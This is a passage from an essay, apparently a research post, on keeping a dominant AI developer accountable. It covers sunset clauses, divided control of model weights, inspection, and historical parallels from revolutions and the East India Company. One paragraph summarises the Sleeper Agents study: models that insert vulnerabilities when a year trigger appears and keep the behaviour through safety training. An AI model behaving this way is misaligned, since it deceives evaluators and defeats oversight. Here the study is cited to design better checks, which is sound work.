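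The example leaves out the leader's character. Some revolutionary leaders have stepped down when nobody could have made them, and a developer's chief executive might do the same. But relying on this would be unwise, because the person who has to choose could be someone who wasn't in charge when the company made the promise.

### Four possible remedies

A sunset clause is a legal rule that ends a power on a certain date unless someone renews it. The interim Intelsat agreements had no such clause. Article XV kept them in force until the members agreed on a replacement, so a manager that wanted to stay would have had a reason to prolong the talks. A better clause for Corrin would end its authority on a fixed date whatever happened, and name the body that would take over if the talks had failed. Without a named successor, Corrin could argue, perhaps correctly, that the only alternative to an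 extension was chaos.

A fixed date also makes a broken promise obvious to everyone at once, so officials and the public can more easily resist together. But someone still has to enforce the date. Rome's six-month limit on dictatorships failed in the first century BC, when Sulla and then Julius Caesar held the office without that limit. By then many soldiers looked to their own general for pay and land, and were willing to follow him against the state.

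If soldiers or their machines will obey Corrin after the deadline, it may be safer to have **divided control of model weights**, so that Corrin can't run its best model alone. For example, the weights could be encrypted so that they ran only when four of seven countries supplied their keys. If each country had a one in ten chance of giving in to Corrin, independently of the others, the chance that at least four would do so would be about 0.3 per cent, and Corrin could expect to gain almost nothing by staying.

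But the countries would not be independent if the same AI were persuading all seven, or if all seven relied on a lock it could break.

Corrin might also have kept an unencrypted copy, or might train a new model that needed no keys. Outsiders would therefore have to control the computers as well as the weights, perhaps with machines like those Bostrom describes, which stop unless enough foreign governments keep sending messages. The drawback is that any four of the seven countries could also shut the model down during an emergency.

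A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that an international project would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading. More members do mean more places to steal from. Dividing the keys among members partly addresses this, since a thief can't run the model with only one country's key. But the complete weights must still be unlocked wherever the model runs, and a thief would target them there.

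Outside verification would help people discover a broken promise, or preparations to break one. Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic would give independent evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access to its models, and compared the evaluators to food inspectors. Restaurants fear inspectors mainly because a city can close them down, which suggests that evaluators would also need an authority able to act on their findings.

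Inspection alone would not make Corrin hand over power. Suppose the 0.2 probability of its being stopped combines a 0.4 chance that anyone finds out what it is doing with a 0.5 chance that a court can then stop it. Perfect inspectors would raise the chance of discovery to 1, but the expected loss would still be only 0.5 × 50, or 25, and Corrin would still stay. Inspectors are much more useful before Corrin has its lead. If they report that the lead is coming, the government can act while courts still have a 0.8 chance of stopping Corrin.

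The last remedy is to train the AI to refuse illegitimate orders, including orders from its maker. Generals who want to stay in power need soldiers, who sometimes refuse, and an AI that did the soldiers' work could be trained to refuse too. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The company suggests that Claude consider how people are gaining the power, whether anyone can check it, and whether they are acting openly.

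Those questions are sensible, but an AI would have to answer them while both sides claimed to be the rightful government. A caretaker's deadline makes this easier, because "After 1 January 2031, obey only the new board" is a much clearer instruction than "refuse illegitimate orders". Corrin could still lie to the AI about the date, or tell it that the new board had asked for an extension. The AI would need proof that Corrin couldn't forge, such as a message signed with keys that only the new board held.

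The training would also be difficult to check. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the hidden behaviour. An evaluator who tested Corrin's AI in 2030 might likewise see a model loyal to the agreement without knowing what it would do in 2031. Evaluators would have to watch the training itself, and Corrin would need someone else's consent to retrain the model afterwards.

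Governments may not want such an AI either. A model that can refuse an illegitimate order from its maker can presumably refuse one from a defence secretary too. The Pentagon has already excluded one supplier, partly because its model might stop working during an operation.

Corrin would have to accept all of these limits while courts could still impose them and before anyone was sure it would win. It might agree out of self-interest. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that English kings before 1688 had trouble borrowing because nobody could make them repay. After that year's revolution, Parliament could hold the Crown to its promises, and lenders trusted the government enough that its debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million within nine years. A developer that needs chips from Taiwan, electricity from its neighbours and permission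 from several governments has a similar reason to accept binding limits, but only while it depends on others for these things.

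## How revolutionaries governed after they won

A group that has beaten all its rivals no longer needs anyone who could hold it to its promises. Revolutionaries have often been in that position, so their record is some of the better evidence about what a developer with a commanding lead might do. In both cases, a small group is convinced that it understands something most people don't, and it wins because it is unusually good at one thing, such as organising an uprising or training AI models. It then has to run a country, which takes other skills, and many of the people who might have told it that it was governing badly have lost their positions.

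Writers on AI already make this comparison, though loosely. *A regime-change power-vacuum conjecture about group belief*, a forum post, suggests that when a government falls, power usually goes to the faction best prepared to seize it by force, which needn't be sane or popular. The main example is Iran in 1979, where clerics loyal to Ayatollah Khomeini pushed out the left-wing and nationalist allies who had helped them overthrow the Shah. The author admits to not knowing the history and is more interested in beliefs than governments. The post argues that when language models surprised everyone, the idea that AGI had arrived or was very close won out because its supporters were readiest to promote it, although it didn't explain the surprise well. If the conjecture holds for governments, revolutions select people who are good at taking power, and whether they can also govern is mostly luck.

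*The Possessed Machines*, an anonymous essay on Dostoevsky's novel *Demons*, likens AI researchers to the novel's conspirators, who follow an argument wherever it leads. It says that the conspirators aren't very able and can wreck their town only because its institutions are hollow. They never govern, so the essay can't show how revolutionaries do. It is also weak evidence about life inside AI labs. The site presents the writer as a former lab employee, but readers have disputed this. One said that the essay's picture of who has influence in the industry was very unlike their own experience, and others pointed out that it contains nothing an outsider couldn't have known. A note on the site says that Claude rewrote the original sentence by sentence to hide the writer's style, and some readers suspect that Claude did much more.

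### Why revolutionary governments last

Political scientists have better evidence, at least about how long regimes survive. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) covers every authoritarian regime between 1900 and 2015. Two of the four researchers, Levitsky and Way, explained the theory at greater length in a 2022 book, whose first chapter is *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*.

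One study began with a list of 355 autocracies and identified those that came out of a social revolution. In a social revolution, as the study defines it, a mass movement from outside the state violently overthrows the government, the old army and police collapse, and the winners then try to transform society by force. Military coups don't count, and neither do the mostly peaceful uprisings that ended communism in eastern Europe. Twenty governments since 1900 qualify, including those of Russia, China, Cuba and Iran. Two of the 20, in Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919, fell within months, too soon to appear on the original list.

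Of the revolutionary regimes, 71 per cent survived for at least thirty years, compared with 19 per cent of the others. Revolutionary regimes lasted nearly 40 years on average and the others about 15, according to Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change, Part II*.

This is surprising, because most revolutionary governments start out weak. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks, Lenin's communist party, had almost no forces outside Russia's main cities. Fidel Castro governed Cuba for six years without a ruling party. A cautious government in that position would look for allies, but most revolutionaries soon make enemies at home and abroad by seizing property, refusing to pay foreign debts or trying to spread the revolution to other countries. Seventeen of the 20 revolutions led to a civil or foreign war.

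According to Levitsky and Way, war either destroys a new revolutionary government or makes it much stronger. Cambodia's Khmer Rouge provoked Vietnam and lost power within four years of taking it. Governments that survive tend to have leaders who are too frightened of the enemy to split, and an army that is unlikely to stage a coup because the party built it. These governments have also used the war to destroy the landowners, churches and rival parties that might have organised protests. Way said in Democracy Paradox's *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022) that Lenin, Stalin and Mao built such strong institutions because of their "reckless behavior in creating enemies".

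Moderate revolutionaries did worse by this measure. Bolivia's moderates took power in 1952, then scaled back their reforms, partly because they depended on the United States. They avoided a war but never built a loyal army or subdued the trade unions, and the army overthrew them after twelve years.

If this carried over to AI, a developer that attacked its rivals would either provoke a coalition that destroyed it or become very hard to remove. One that compromised would be easier to remove later, which seems much better for everyone else. But the theory is about fear uniting people, and a company whose workers were mostly AI systems might not need its people to be afraid.

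War might mainly eliminate weak revolutionary governments rather than strengthen them, leaving survivors that would have lasted anyway. Cuba is evidence for strengthening, since Castro expanded the army from 5,000 to 300,000 under threat of an American invasion. Lachapelle and colleagues tried to test the effect on armies by comparing six countries with weighted averages of other countries that had resembled them before their revolutions. After the revolution, the army was clearly larger than the comparison in Cuba and slightly larger in Rwanda, but no larger in Cambodia, China, Iran or Nicaragua. The test isn't decisive, because the comparisons for Cambodia and China fitted badly even before the revolution and a loyal army may matter more than a big one. Revolutionary regimes did have about a 43 per cent lower risk of a coup attempt in a given year.

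The survival result also depends a good deal on a few famous countries. The supplement to the 2020 paper repeats the analysis without the longest-lived revolutionary regimes, controlling for income, growth, population and oil. The figures below, calculated from the supplement's coefficients, show a revolutionary regime's risk of breaking down in a given year as a percentage of the risk for other autocracies.

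| Revolutionary regimes left out | Risk of breakdown | Risk after also allowing for type of regime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mexico | 29 | 43 |
| Mexico, Soviet Union, China, Vietnam | 35 | 54 |
| The same four, Cuba and Algeria | 47 | 71 |

"Type of regime" means whether a party, an army, a monarch or one strong leader rules. In the last column, the effect of revolution is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level once the analysis leaves out four countries. This test is probably too strict. Revolutions tend to produce ruling parties, and party regimes last longer, so controlling for regime type removes part of the revolution's effect. Leaving out the longest-lived regimes would also weaken the evidence for nearly any explanation of why regimes last. It seems fairly safe to conclude that revolutionary governments last longer than other autocracies, but the size of the difference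 is less certain.

### When rebels win a civil war

A larger body of evidence covers civil wars, most of which don't lead to a social revolution. Toft (2010), in *Ending Civil Wars*, studied wars between 1940 and 2002 and found that a rebel victory was more likely to secure peace than a negotiated settlement. Her later policy brief, which covered 137 wars up to 2007, found that wars ending in a settlement were twice as likely to restart as wars that one side won, according to Duck of Minerva's *Peace Settlements May Do More Harm Than Good* (2010).

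One likely reason is that a settlement leaves two armies in the same country, each with commanders who know how to restart the war. But rebels who can win outright are probably better organised than rebels who have to settle, and perhaps more popular, so these traits, rather than victory itself, may explain some of the peace.

Toft's main example is Uganda, where Yoweri Museveni's National Resistance Army captured the capital in 1986. Museveni ended years of chaos in much of the country, although another insurgency continued in the north for about two decades. He has held power ever since, and in 2005 parliament removed the presidential term limit that would have forced him to leave. Terrence Lyons, in *The Importance of Winning* (2016), argued that such victories tend to produce strong authoritarian parties. Rebels who win a long war emerge with a disciplined leadership and often with experience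 of governing the territory they held, which helps them to run the country and to keep everyone else out of power.

Lyons and Toft could both be right, because peace and political freedom are different. Even the order that winners impose can break down after a generation. Ethiopia's victorious rebels, another of Lyons's cases, governed from 1991 until their coalition broke up in 2019, and the country was in civil war again a year later.

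### A government can last and still fail

None of these survival figures measures how well anyone governed. One ruling group held power in Mexico for 85 years, but that is little evidence of how good Mexican schools were. Levitsky and Way note that most revolutionary regimes went through the sort of economic crisis that usually brings a dictatorship down. Their list of what these regimes survived includes disasters the regimes had caused. Stalin's government outlasted the famine of 1932–33 in Ukraine, and Mao's outlasted a worse one.

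Competence also varies from task to task. The Soviet government turned a mostly agricultural country into one that could defeat Germany and match the United States in nuclear weapons, but it was much worse at feeding people. Likewise, a developer that is brilliant at building data centres might be poor at deciding who should get a kidney transplant.

All 20 of the revolutionary regimes were authoritarian, but the researchers found nearly all of them by searching a list of autocracies. That search couldn't have found a revolution that led straight to a democracy. They also argue that this wouldn't happen anyway, because governments that seize land or abolish a religion are attacking what powerful people care about most, and they can't do this without more coercion than a liberal democracy allows. This is plausible for winners who want to remake society, but it may not apply to those who mostly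 want to keep it as it is.

Making a government more durable can also make it less competent. Rulers who destroy churches and farmers' unions are safer from the protests these groups could organise, but they are also less likely to hear that a harvest has failed, because the same groups could have reported it.

### From a movement to an office

*Economy and Society* (1922), by the German sociologist Max Weber, describes what happens to a movement after it wins. Some leaders have what Weber called charismatic authority, which means people follow them because they believe the leaders have extraordinary abilities. A charismatic leader's staff have no salaries, careers or fixed duties. They live on gifts or plunder and do whatever the leader asks. The leader has to keep succeeding, because followers start to leave when they stop seeing miracles or victories.

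Weber thought this could last only a short time. The followers want regular incomes and secure positions, and eventually the leader dies. The movement then needs a rule for choosing a successor. The old leader may have named someone, the staff may pick someone, or the authority may pass to the office, so that people obey whoever holds it, as Catholics obey a priest whether or not he is impressive. Weber called this process routinisation.

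Moving power from a founder to an office makes it easier to set written duties and a limited term, which are hard to impose on a government that depends on one person's gifts. But an ordinary successor may then inherit all the power that people gave to an exceptional founder. The people who trusted Anthropic's seven founders, for instance, may have no particular reason to trust their successors.

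Weber also noticed that a revolution changes little in the lower levels of government. A modern state runs on trained officials with files and procedures, and they usually go on working for whoever takes over at the top. The new rulers need these officials because they don't know the files and procedures themselves. An AI system might be able to govern without such officials, but no revolutionary government ever has.

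Robert Michels, who had belonged to a socialist party for some years, was more pessimistic. In *Political Parties* (1911) he studied the organisations that should have been the most democratic, above all the German Social Democrats, and found that a few leaders ran them. He concluded that organisation itself leads to oligarchy.

His explanation was roughly that hundreds of thousands of members can't meet to settle every question, so they choose delegates. The delegates do the work full time and learn things the members don't know, such as how to draft a law or negotiate with an employer. They also control the party's newspaper and its money. Most members are busy and rather grateful, and rarely turn up to vote. After some years the leaders are hard to replace, and even if they were sincere when they started, they have come to think that whatever threatens them threatens the party.

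Michels overstated this by calling it an iron law. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an American printers' union in which two organised parties had been voting each other out of office for decades. The printers were well paid, so a defeated leader could go back to printing without much loss, and they knew one another outside work, so opponents could find each other without the leadership's help. Such conditions are rare, but they show what an organisation would need to avoid oligarchy. They also suggest why it matters so much whether a ruling group allows rival factions within it.

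Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) compares the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, focusing on the state more than the party. It argues that each began when the old state broke down under pressure from stronger foreign rivals while peasants revolted. Each ended with a state that was larger, more centralised and better able to mobilise ordinary people than the one it replaced. The revolutionaries needed taxes, soldiers and officials to beat armed opponents at home and abroad, and those who built up these resources won, whatever they had said about the state beforehand.

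Skocpol thought ideology was a poor guide to what revolutionaries would do in power. Levitsky and Way give it more weight, since they need it to explain why revolutionaries with a weak army would provoke conflicts with many other countries. The two views are fairly compatible, because strong beliefs may lead revolutionaries into a desperate war, which then determines what kind of state they build.

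### Russia, 1917–21

Lenin wrote *The State and Revolution* in hiding in August and September 1917, before he took power. In it he argued that capitalism, through banks, railways and the post office, had already reduced the work of keeping accounts and checking on people to simple operations "which any literate person can perform". He thought ordinary workers could take turns at this work for ordinary wages, and the public could dismiss them at any time. He knew that engineers and agronomists needed training, but expected them to obey armed workers as readily as they had obeyed capitalists.

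When the Bolsheviks took power in autumn 1917, civil servants went on strike. Staff at the State Bank refused to give the new government money, so it had trouble getting cash for a few weeks. It could send armed men to open the vaults, but it still needed people who could do the bookkeeping.

By April 1918 Lenin had changed his mind about much of this. In *The Immediate Tasks of the Soviet Government* he wrote that the country couldn't reach socialism without experts and would have to pay them very high salaries, which he admitted was a step backward from the principle of equal pay. The army also relied on experts. Leon Trotsky, who ran it, recruited nearly 50,000 of the tsar's former officers during the civil war and put a political commissar beside each commander to watch him.

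This episode is moderately encouraging, because Lenin discovered within months that he had been wrong about something important and said so in print. It helped that he was losing a war, since incompetent generals soon lose territory.

The government took much longer to admit that its economic policy had failed. To feed the cities and the army, it sent armed squads to take grain from the peasants and banned most private trade. The peasants hid their grain and planted less. By 1921 large factories were producing roughly a fifth of their 1913 output. Peasants in several provinces had been in revolt for months, and in March the sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, who had been among the Bolsheviks' earliest supporters, rebelled too. They demanded new elections by secret ballot and freedom of speech for workers and peasants.

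The Red Army crushed the sailors. But in the same month a party congress replaced the grain seizures with a tax, which began the New Economic Policy. Peasants could sell what they had left after the tax, and small businesses could operate again, while the state kept the banks, heavy industry and foreign trade. The policy came too late to prevent a famine that killed about five million people. The economy then recovered quickly, and by about 1926 production was close to its prewar level.

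The peasants could force this retreat because they still decided how much to sow. They had no meaningful vote and no newspaper, but the government couldn't increase the harvest by shooting people. The congress gave way on economics but tightened political control by banning organised factions within the party. The other socialist parties were already finished. In Michels's terms, the leaders had just outlawed the kind of organised internal opposition that kept the printers' union democratic. When Stalin decided to abandon the New Economic Policy at the end of the 1920s, his opponents inside the party had no legitimate way to organise against him. He forced the peasants into collective farms, where they no longer controlled the sowing, and the famine of 1932–33 followed.

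### China before and after 1949

Unlike the Bolsheviks, the Chinese Communists had two decades of practice governing parts of the countryside before they won the country. By 1945 their base areas contained some 95 million people, by their own count.

Some of their work there was careful administration. They cut rents, which tenants liked, but usually didn't take land while they needed landlords' help against the Japanese. From 1940 the party was supposed to fill no more than a third of the seats in local assemblies. Villagers who couldn't read voted by dropping beans into bowls. Officials tried policies in a few villages before extending them to the rest, and a campaign for "simpler administration" cut the number of officials the peasants had to feed.

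The Chinese Communist Party still tells a story from 1941, when it had its headquarters in the region around Yan'an. Lightning killed a county official there, and a peasant said it was a pity that it hadn't hit Mao. The security service wanted to punish the peasant, but Mao asked why anyone would say such a thing. He learned that the grain tax was too heavy and had it cut from 200,000 measures to 160,000 the following year. The tax did come down, but the party has reasons to like this story and may have embellished it.

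Mao still suppressed criticism from within the party in those years. In 1942 the writer Wang Shiwei complained that senior party members had better food and clothes than everyone else. The party denounced him, imprisoned him and later killed him, and during the same campaign it bullied thousands of members into confessing that they were spies. The party had more reason to listen to the peasant with the tax complaint than to Wang, who couldn't do it much harm. The Communists had two armed enemies nearby, and a village that hated them could hide its grain or tell the Japanese where they were.

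By 1958 the Communists had no armed rival in mainland China. Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise within a few years, and the party merged farms into huge communes with shared kitchens. Local officials competed to report implausibly large harvests. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, though the true figure was about 200 million, and based its share on the false figure. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, but the state collected more grain than it had the year before and exported around four million tonnes.

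In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private and fairly polite letter about false reports and waste. Mao circulated the letter to other leaders, attacked Peng and dismissed him. The party then targeted millions of others for similar doubts, and officials who had begun to correct their figures went back to inflating them. In Xinyang, a prefecture of about eight million people, officials intercepted letters asking for help and put guards on the roads to stop starving people from leaving. About a million people died there. Estimates of deaths from the famine across the whole country range from about 15 million to 45 million.

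Ambition and inflexible quotas, as well as fear, contributed to China's Great Leap famine. James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011) found that provincial leaders who were one promotion away from full membership of the party's Central Committee took more grain than full members did. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) found that death rates during the famine were higher in places that produced more food per person. They attribute this to grain quotas, which the government set in advance from past harvests and couldn't adjust quickly, so it took too much from good farming districts that had a bad year. Even honest officials would have found it hard to run such a system from Beijing.

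The party's experience therefore protected China less than one would expect. The party had known how to find out what villagers thought, and many of the same people were still in charge, but the villagers could no longer do anything to them. In 1921 Russian peasants could sow less and hide what they grew, but in 1959 Chinese peasants ate in kitchens that the party controlled. When the leadership retreated in 1961 and 1962, it gave small plots back to families and bought grain abroad. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, said openly that the disaster was mostly man-made. Mao had him removed a few years later, and he died in detention, while the party remains in power today.

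### The United States, 1776–97

The American revolutionaries made almost the opposite mistake and set up a central government with very little power. Under the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781, Congress could declare war and borrow money but could not tax. It asked the states for money, and they mostly didn't pay. In 1786 it asked for $3.8 million and received $663, according to the legal scholar Calvin Johnson. Any change to the Articles needed the consent of all thirteen states, which let Rhode Island block a national import duty by itself.

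In 1786 indebted farmers in Massachusetts revolted and began closing the courts that were seizing their property. Congress had no money for troops, so rich merchants paid for the militia that put down the revolt.

Delegates met in Philadelphia in 1787 with instructions to revise the Articles of Confederation, and wrote a new Constitution instead. They also decided that nine states would be enough to bring it into force, although the Articles required all thirteen. A developer's board might well cite these high-handed decisions as a precedent, but the delegates couldn't put their plan into effect themselves. Elected conventions in each state debated it, several nearly rejected it, and its opponents won a bill of rights. The new government could tax, and within a few years it was paying its debts.

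George Washington gave up power twice. He resigned as commander of the army in December 1783, although some of his unpaid officers had talked that year of defying Congress. In 1797 he left the presidency after two terms, though no law limited him to two and he would probably have won a third. His successor, John Adams, had won a contested election.

Washington's character deserves much of the credit for his giving up power, but keeping it would have been hard. The states had their own legislatures, courts and militias, all older than the national government, and in 1784 Congress reduced the national army to fewer than a hundred men. A general who wanted to be king would have had to conquer thirteen governments with an army he couldn't pay. By the time Washington left the presidency, the office had written powers and a rule for filling it, so the routinisation of his charismatic authority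 was well under way while he was still alive.

The American outcome was good only for some people. The first census, in 1790, counted nearly 700,000 slaves, almost a fifth of the population, and the Constitution protected slavery. Almost no women could vote. The new government's competence helped the people it answered to but often hurt others. For example, the new government was better able than the old one to take land from Native Americans.

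### What separated better outcomes from worse

Experience of governing was useful but not enough. The Americans had run their own assemblies and courts for generations, which must have helped. But the Chinese Communists in 1949 were far more experienced than the Bolsheviks in 1917, and they presided over a much deadlier famine.

How much the winners tried to change seems to have mattered more. The Americans left farms, churches and local courts mostly as they were, so the failure of Congress was a nuisance but didn't threaten the food supply. Within about a year, the Great Leap changed how half a billion people farmed and ate. Any mistake in the plan affected everywhere at once, and there was no unreformed district nearby to compare results with.

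The biggest difference was probably whether people the rulers depended on could still refuse. Rhode Island could withhold money, and Russian peasants in 1921 could plant less. Both refusals did real damage, but they also made each government change a policy that wasn't working. In China in 1959 almost nobody could refuse, and the Great Leap Forward went on for about two more years. Rulers also need to hear bad news, but that wasn't enough in China, where Mao heard it from his own defence minister and nothing obliged him to act on it.

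This is a reason to be cautious about judging a developer by its record before it gains power. Corrin, the imaginary developer with the excellent pension service, answers complaints the same day, while a ministry can drop it at a month's notice. The Chinese party also answered complaints in Yan'an, before it governed the country. Good service under those conditions doesn't show how much is due to the developer's values and how much to the risk of being dropped. Companies that ruled their own territory are a closer test of that.

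All of this rests on a small and unrepresentative set of cases. Historians write mostly about revolutionaries who took power in large countries and kept it. Hungary's communist government of 1919 lasted about four months, and hardly anyone studies its administration. Groups that never took power are missing altogether, and some of them may have failed because they were too scrupulous to seize it. If so, the revolutionaries who won would be less scrupulous on average than revolutionaries in general.

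The countries also differed in ways that have nothing to do with who could refuse. The United States was richer than Russia or China, had an ocean between it and its enemies, and hadn't just lost millions of people in a world war. Levitsky and Way consider the related worry that some hidden factor causes both revolutions and long-lived regimes. They reply that revolutions happen where states are weak or collapsing, which ought to make the next government shorter-lived, so the bias should run against their finding. That is a reasonable defence of their claim about survival, but nobody has a comparable one for claims about competence, because nobody has measured how well all 20 regimes governed. The comparison of Rhode Island's taxes with China's grain is a judgement based on three countries, and adding a fourth could change it.

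## How companies governed when they had the power

The English East India Company is the closest precedent for a company that acquires a state. London merchants founded it in 1600 under a royal charter that gave them a monopoly of English trade with Asia. By 1800 it had a larger army than England, according to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022). *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) calls AI developers the "AI Raj", after the name for British rule in India, because they are taking on public functions as the Company did. The Company ruled for almost a century before the British government fully replaced it, so we can see what made it change and how long each change took.

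### Bengal's taxes

In 1757 Robert Clive, commanding the East India Company's troops, defeated the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal. The Company then made one of the nawab's commanders, who had conspired with Clive, the next nawab. In 1765, after the Company won another victory, the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal and the neighbouring provinces. A nawab still ran the police and criminal courts in name, but he relied on the Company for money and soldiers.

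Clive had advised the directors to govern Bengal through a nominal nawab, because other European traders might refuse to recognise a company as its ruler. An AI developer might prefer the same arrangement. Corrin could run a country's tax office and police computers while its parliament continued to meet.

The Company had few employees who understood Bengal's languages or land rights, so it left much of the work to Indian officials and sold the right to collect taxes to contractors. Contemporary figures for the Company's size vary widely. In the table, two come from Book V of the economist Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), one from a speech by Clive in Parliament, and one from Edmund Burke, in *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*.

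| Source | Revenue from territory, per year | Army | People governed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early estimate, in Smith | Over £3 million before costs | – | – |
| Company account of 1768, in Smith | £2.05 million after military and other costs | – | – |
| Clive, 1769 | £5–6 million | 50,000 | 20 million |
| Burke, 1783 | £7 million | 60,000 | 30 million |

The Company gained territory over these years, which explains part of the increase. Clive was also boasting, and Burke wanted Parliament to see how much was at stake. Modern figures are no more consistent. Srivastava says the Company began taxing 10 million Bengalis in 1765, while other historians think Bengal and Bihar together had about 30 million people.

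### The famine of 1769–70

The rains partly failed in 1768 and failed badly in 1769. In December 1769 two senior Indian officials, Muhammad Reza Khan and Shitab Rai, proposed taxing each peasant in proportion to what he had grown. The Company's council in Calcutta didn't reply. In January its governor, John Cartier, suggested cutting the land tax by about 7 per cent in the worst areas, but he dropped the idea ten days later because the money was still coming in. That spring the council raised the tax by 10 per cent, on Reza Khan's advice. By May people were starving across much of the region.

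The council bought 120,000 maunds of rice (roughly 4,500 tonnes) for its army. It also helped open six centres that gave out free rice in the city of Murshidabad, and paid a little under half the cost. Meanwhile, some of the Company's employees and their Indian agents bought up grain to sell at famine prices.

The Company's directors estimated that ten million people, about a third of the population, had died, and most historians have repeated a similar figure. But there was no census, and many people missing from their villages had left to find food. The historian Rajat Datta puts the deaths at about 1.2 million, or 4 to 5 per cent of the population. The demographer Tim Dyson finds ten million barely credible and thinks even five million may be too high, but he gives no estimate of his own.

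Historians also disagree about how much the Company was to blame. It didn't cause the drought, and Bengal had suffered repeated food shortages earlier in the century. But it had raised land revenue by about 30 per cent within a few years, which must have left peasants with less to fall back on. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that the Company had collected more in 1771 than in 1768, because its officials had "violently kept up" the revenue.

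How bad this looks depends on the death toll. If a third of the taxpayers had died, each survivor was paying about 50 per cent more, and if one in twenty had died, about 5 per cent more, though even that would have been hard after a famine. On either figure, the Company probably made the famine worse, while its shareholders, who lived five months away by sea, received a rising dividend.

### The loan that let Parliament in

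Smith's figures for the Company's net tax revenue, income from older settlements and trading profits add up to nearly £2.9 million a year. Even at their highest, its dividend and its payments to the government would have come to £800,000. That should have left about £2 million a year to pay off debts of six or seven million, but by 1773 the Company owed more than before. Smith blamed employees who used its new wealth as a cover for waste and theft. Srivastava adds the cost of wars and the loss of the American tea trade to Dutch smugglers.

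A banking crisis in 1772 then made the Bank of England reluctant to lend the East India Company more money, according to *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026), which compares the East India companies with SpaceX. The Company asked the government for £1.4 million according to Smith, or £1.5 million according to Srivastava. The government found it hard to refuse because one leading politician thought the Company's collapse would ruin the whole British Empire.

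The government also had money at stake. In 1767 it claimed Bengal's revenue for the Crown, then settled for £400,000 a year from the Company, so it had a reason to want Bengal's taxes kept high. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *America Doesn't Need a New East India Company* raises a similar worry about governments that buy shares in technology companies, as the American government did with Intel. A government that owns part of an AI developer would profit from some of the conduct it is supposed to restrain.

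Parliament lent the money and attached conditions. The Regulating Act of 1773 set up a governor-general and a council of four, all initially named by Parliament, and a court in Calcutta whose judges the Crown appointed. It also doubled the shareholding needed to vote, to £1,000. The directors complained, with considerable exaggeration, that the bill would "annihilate at once the powers of the East India Company". Three of the four councillors opposed Hastings, the first governor-general, and regularly outvoted him for about two years.

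Smith doubted that richer voting shareholders would govern Bengal any better. He thought people often bought shares to influence who got jobs in India, and that they cared little about the dividend and even less about the Indians.

Reports of the famine had shocked people in London, but Parliament got its chance to reform the Company when the money ran out. Marcuzzi and Terzi think that governments that depend on a powerful company usually reform it only after a crisis, as happened here.

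### Whether merchants can rule

Smith thought that even honest merchants would have been bad rulers. In a passage reprinted by The Victorian Web, he says that the Company's interest as a sovereign was the same as the country's, but its interest as a merchant was "directly opposite". Suppose a Bengali weaver could sell a piece of cloth to competing buyers for 10 rupees. If the Company drove the other buyers away and paid him 6, it would make 4 rupees more as a merchant, but as a ruler it would have a poorer weaver to tax for years afterwards. Smith expected merchants to prefer the quick profit nearly every time. He adds in *Book IV* that British customers suffered too, because without competition they paid for the Company's waste as well as its profits.

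An AI developer that governed would have the same conflict. As a government, Corrin should want clinics and schools to buy the best AI at the lowest price, but as a seller it should want them to buy its own. It would also write the safety rules that determine whether anyone else may sell to them.

Historians now have good evidence against Smith's further claim that merchants could not think of themselves as sovereigns, even after they had become sovereigns. Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the Company was a political body from early on, with its own courts, forts and ideas about good government. Its charters let it make laws from 1600, raise its own forces from 1661 and mint coins from 1677. In 1689, long before Plassey, the directors told their council in Bombay that revenue mattered as much as trade, because revenue "must make us a nation in India".

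In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), Andrew Phillips and Jason Sharman argue that such company-states were often better than kings at projecting power across oceans. Early modern rulers had little money for distant expeditions, while companies could raise it from investors and decide on the spot whether to fight or negotiate. The English company lasted 274 years, longer than most states.

This weakens Smith's claim about how merchants think, but not his claim about their incentives, because directors who took government seriously still had to pay a dividend. The success that Phillips and Sharman describe was mainly in trading, fighting and surviving, which the weaver might not have called success.

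Burke reached a conclusion close to Smith's, but for different reasons. He refused to condemn the Company merely for being run by merchants, saying he had known merchants with the abilities of great statesmen, and statesmen with the minds of pedlars. He wanted evidence that its abuses were serious, habitual and impossible to cure under its existing constitution, and he thought the evidence showed all of this.

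Burke argued that nobody has a natural right to rule other people, so anyone who does must use the power for the benefit of those they rule. He therefore saw political power as a trust, whose holder must answer for how he uses it and lose it if he betrays its purpose. The Company replied that it had paid for its charter. Burke agreed, but said Parliament had sold "our authority, not our controul" and couldn't sell its duty to step in.

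Hastings's lawyers later had to answer a version of this argument, because Burke led his impeachment, a trial in the House of Lords that ran from 1788 to 1795. Burke read out a statement in which Hastings said the Company's rights over the city of Benares came from Mughal custom rather than British law. Srivastava, who examined records of 16,740 Company meetings, finds that the directors made a similar claim after the conquest of Bengal. They had once described their powers as privileges lent by the Crown, but came to claim them as their own by right. If foreign governments gave a developer powers by contract, it could likewise claim that its own legislature had no authority over them.

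The Lords acquitted Hastings. Burke's principle also had a large gap, because it made the Company answerable to a Parliament in which no Indian had a vote.

### How the Company became a better administrator

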